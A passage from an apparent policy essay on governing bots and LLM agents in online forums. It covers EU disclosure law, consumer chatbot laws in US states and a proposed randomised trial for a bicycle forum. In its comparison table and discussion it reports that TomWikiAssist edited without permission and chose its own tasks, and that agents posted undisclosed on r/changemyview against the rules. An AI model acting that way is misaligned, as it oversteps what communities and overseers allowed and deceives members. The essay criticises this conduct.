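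The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties but aren't binding. They list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered, and say that an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. Reddit's "App" label discloses only that an account is artificial. A notice only in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant", so TomWikiAssist's account name would not have counted as disclosure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

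The law leaves several gaps for online communities:

- Simple rule-based replies don't count as AI, so a bot like HagermanBot would fall outside Article 50.
- People who use an AI system for purely personal purposes have no duties under the Act as users, although the provider still has to build in the disclosure.
- Platforms that merely host AI-generated content aren't responsible for labelling it, although the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.
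- The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science.

Because of the last gap, a secret experiment like the one on r/changemyview might not violate Article 50, depending on how the researchers built their system. Research ethics and data-protection law would still apply.

American laws mostly address chatbots that talk with individual consumers, not agents that post in public forums. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. In January, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) observed that state disclosure laws, apart from New York's, appeared to cover only one-to-one exchanges between chatbots and consumers. Maine's, for example, applies to bots used in trade or commerce. An agent that gives free advice in a public thread on the bicycle forum would probably fall outside such laws, so the forum needs its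 own disclosure rule. It would need rules for its other requirements even if the law covered disclosure, because a labelled agent can still be a nuisance.

### An operator who answers, and a narrow job

An operator who answers complaints gives members someone to persuade, as Sensemaker persuaded Hagerman. The operator can use a pseudonym, since publishing a real name can expose a volunteer to harassment, but must reply to members and be able to stop the agent. Volunteers can't be on call all night, so the forum's moderators should also be able to stop the agent, or it should run only when its operator is available.

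Giving an agent a narrow job prevents it from gaining influence that nobody discussed. Limits on what it can do probably matter more than limits on its subject. A bicycle forum might let an agent answer questions about any part of a bicycle, but not remove comments, vote or send private messages. These limits make less use of a language model's ability to handle requests that nobody foresaw, which is part of what makes it useful. In sensitive cases, a person could approve each action before the agent takes it. Krafft and colleagues recommend such partial supervision and cite Munger's Twitter experiment, in which a person checked the subjects, partly to avoid targeting minors.

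### Limiting how much members read from agents

Limiting agents' share of the discussion prevents them from making their habits look like everyone's. The experiments on conventions don't support any particular percentage, so any limit the forum chooses will be a cautious guess. The limit should apply to comments rather than accounts, and it should cover all agents together because separate operators may be using the same model.

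Some questions will go unanswered once the agents reach their limit. A waiting period could help. If agents may not answer a question until it has gone two hours without a human reply, Ana gets the first chance to respond, and the agents' comments go where people are most likely to need them. The limit on votes should be zero, since a vote only shows that a member approves. Hidden agents will ignore all these limits, so the limits restrain only honest operators.

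### Explanation, appeal and opting out

Explanations and appeals prevent members from learning the wrong lesson from a program's mistake. An explanation should state the norm in ordinary words, which helps honest members without giving spammers the exact pattern to avoid. Appeals take moderators' time. If a filter wrongly removes 294 comments and one author in five appeals, moderators have about 59 more cases to read. But those cases also help them find and fix failing rules, provided that whoever hears the appeal can change the rule as well as restore the comment.

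Letting people opt out is a good idea when the program mainly affects the person who opts out, as with greetings, praise or added signatures. It makes no sense for spam filters, because spammers would opt out. It also offers less protection than it seems to, because someone who has turned off the program's replies still reads threads that the program has influenced.

An opt-out can hide discontent, as HagermanBot's probably did. The forum could treat a large number of opt-outs as a complaint, for example by holding a new vote if one active member in ten has opted out.

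### Adapting to local custom

An agent that adapts to local custom is less likely to replace it with habits from its training. In the tangram game, Chen and colleagues told some agents to imitate their partners, and those agents had less influence on the group's ideas.

However, an agent that adapts to everything will pick up a community's contempt for beginners as readily as its habit of marking solved threads "fixed". It may also preserve norms that members are abandoning, if it learned them from five years of old discussions. The better it fits in, the more easily members will mistake it for a person, which makes it more important to disclose that it is automated. The forum would do best to have the agent copy harmless conventions and to discuss openly what it should do about disputed norms.

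### How four programs measure up

Finally, the operator must measure what the program does to the community and promise beforehand to withdraw it if the results are bad. This prevents a harmful program from staying just because people have got used to it. It also requires some tedious record-keeping and may waste a lot of programming.

| Requirement | HagermanBot | AutoModerator | r/changemyview agents | TomWikiAssist |
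|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | From one committee member | From moderators | No; rules forbade it | No |
| Disclosure | Yes | Account yes, patterns often not | No | After a warning |
| Operator who answers | Yes | Moderators, if the rule's author is still there | Only afterwards | Named late; reviewed no edits beforehand |
| Narrow job | Yes | Depends on the rules | Grew without new ethics review, moderators said | No; it chose the articles |
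| Limited share | No; more edits than any person | No; automation makes most removals | Small, but with no agreed limit | One account, with no agreed limit |
| Explanation and appeal | Yes | Sometimes | No | Explained itself at length |
| Opt-out | Within a week | No | No | No |
| Local custom | Missed unusual signatures | Yes, unless moderators copy rules | Copied the style, broke the rules | Partly |
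| Measurement and withdrawal | None reported | Seldom | Measured persuasion, not norms | None reported |

Counting the failures in each column would be misleading, because each requirement matters more in some cases than in others. AutoModerator doesn't let spammers opt out, nor should it. TomWikiAssist explained itself more fully than any of the others, but this didn't make up for acting without permission. The agents on r/changemyview wrote very little of what members read, but they are the clearest violation because members could neither recognise nor refuse them. HagermanBot met many of the requirements and still caused a furious row, but members knew whom to complain to and reached a compromise within days.

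### When a norm deserves to change from outside

If bots always needed a community's permission to influence its norms, the worst communities would be the most protected from change, because a community of harassers would never permit a bot that discourages harassment. Munger didn't ask the men who used racial slurs whether they wanted to be rebuked, and it would have been absurd to ask.

Operators of automated participants should not need a community's permission to try to change a norm that seriously harms people who have no say in it. They could keep this exception from covering everything they dislike by limiting it to conduct that already violates the law or the platform's rules. Insults and threats would qualify, but a bicycle forum's dislike of electric bicycles would not.

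Trying to change a norm doesn't require giving up disclosure. An outsider can object openly as an outsider and let members judge the objection. An operator who fears retaliation could give their name to the platform without publishing it. Disguise would be easier to justify if it achieved more, but the disguised bots in the largest randomised trial had almost no effect on insults. Munger's most effective account did better, and it may have worked partly because the men it addressed thought it belonged to their group. Giving up that advantage is a real loss, but it has to be weighed against the suspicion that disguised accounts create when people discover them.

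### A trial before adoption

The bicycle forum could test an agent before adopting it. The agent might reply to newcomers' first questions, ask for missing details and link to old threads about the same fault. Members would first vote on whether to hold the trial. The agent would carry a label naming its operator, and a notice at the top of the forum would explain the trial to newcomers and let them opt out.

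The forum should assign half of newcomers at random to the agent and the rest to human members, who would answer their questions. The main measure could be the share of all newcomers who return within a month and ask another question in which they explain what they tried. Newcomers who leave count as failures, so the agent can't look successful by driving away careless people. The members who judge the questions shouldn't know which newcomers the agent answered.

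Suppose 20% of newcomers currently do this and the forum hopes for 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 newcomers.

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With 100 newcomers a month, the trial would take almost six months. A smaller forum could run the trial jointly with similar forums, or accept that its own trial will detect only large effects.

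Randomising newcomers won't show whether Ana has stopped correcting people, because she would probably stop in both groups. The forum could also switch the agent off completely for randomly chosen two-week periods, and compare how often regulars answer or correct newcomers with it on and with it off. Habits can carry over from one period to the next, so this comparison will tend to miss slow changes. The agent should also be off for a full month at the end, to show whether newcomers still say what they tried when it isn't there.

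Members should answer a short anonymous questionnaire before the trial, at the end of it and after the month without the agent. Besides asking what members expect newcomers to do and regulars to disapprove of, it should include two further questions:

- Would you yourself disapprove of a newcomer who didn't say what they had tried?
- How confident are you that the unlabelled accounts you talk to are people?

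Comparing members' own disapproval with the disapproval they expect from regulars shows whether they are misjudging one another. To measure opinions of the agent itself, the forum could adapt the scale that Smith, Alam and colleagues developed in surveys of 820 Reddit users. It separately measures how well people think bots govern a community and how much tension they think bots cause. The scale dates from 2022, before communities had much experience of LLM agents. It also records only perceptions, so a high score wouldn't show that the agent had done any good. The forum should report newcomers' answers separately from those of regulars.

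Before the agent starts, the forum should decide what would justify switching it off. Moderators should do so at once if the agent tells someone that a cracked frame is safe to ride, does something outside its job, or causes a problem when nobody can reach the operator. For slower harms, such as regulars answering fewer questions or newcomers leaving sooner, the forum should set limits beforehand and check them on two fixed dates. Weekly checks would make false alarms likely. With 24 independent weekly comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be about 71% even if the agent had no effect (1 − 0.95²⁴).

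A lack of benefit is also a reason to stop. Oda and colleagues thought it would be ethically problematic to collect more data once their awards seemed to do no good. The bicycle forum's agent should therefore leave when the trial ends and return only if members see the results and vote to bring it back. If it stayed by default, anyone who wanted it gone would have to organise a campaign, which newcomers are the least able to do.
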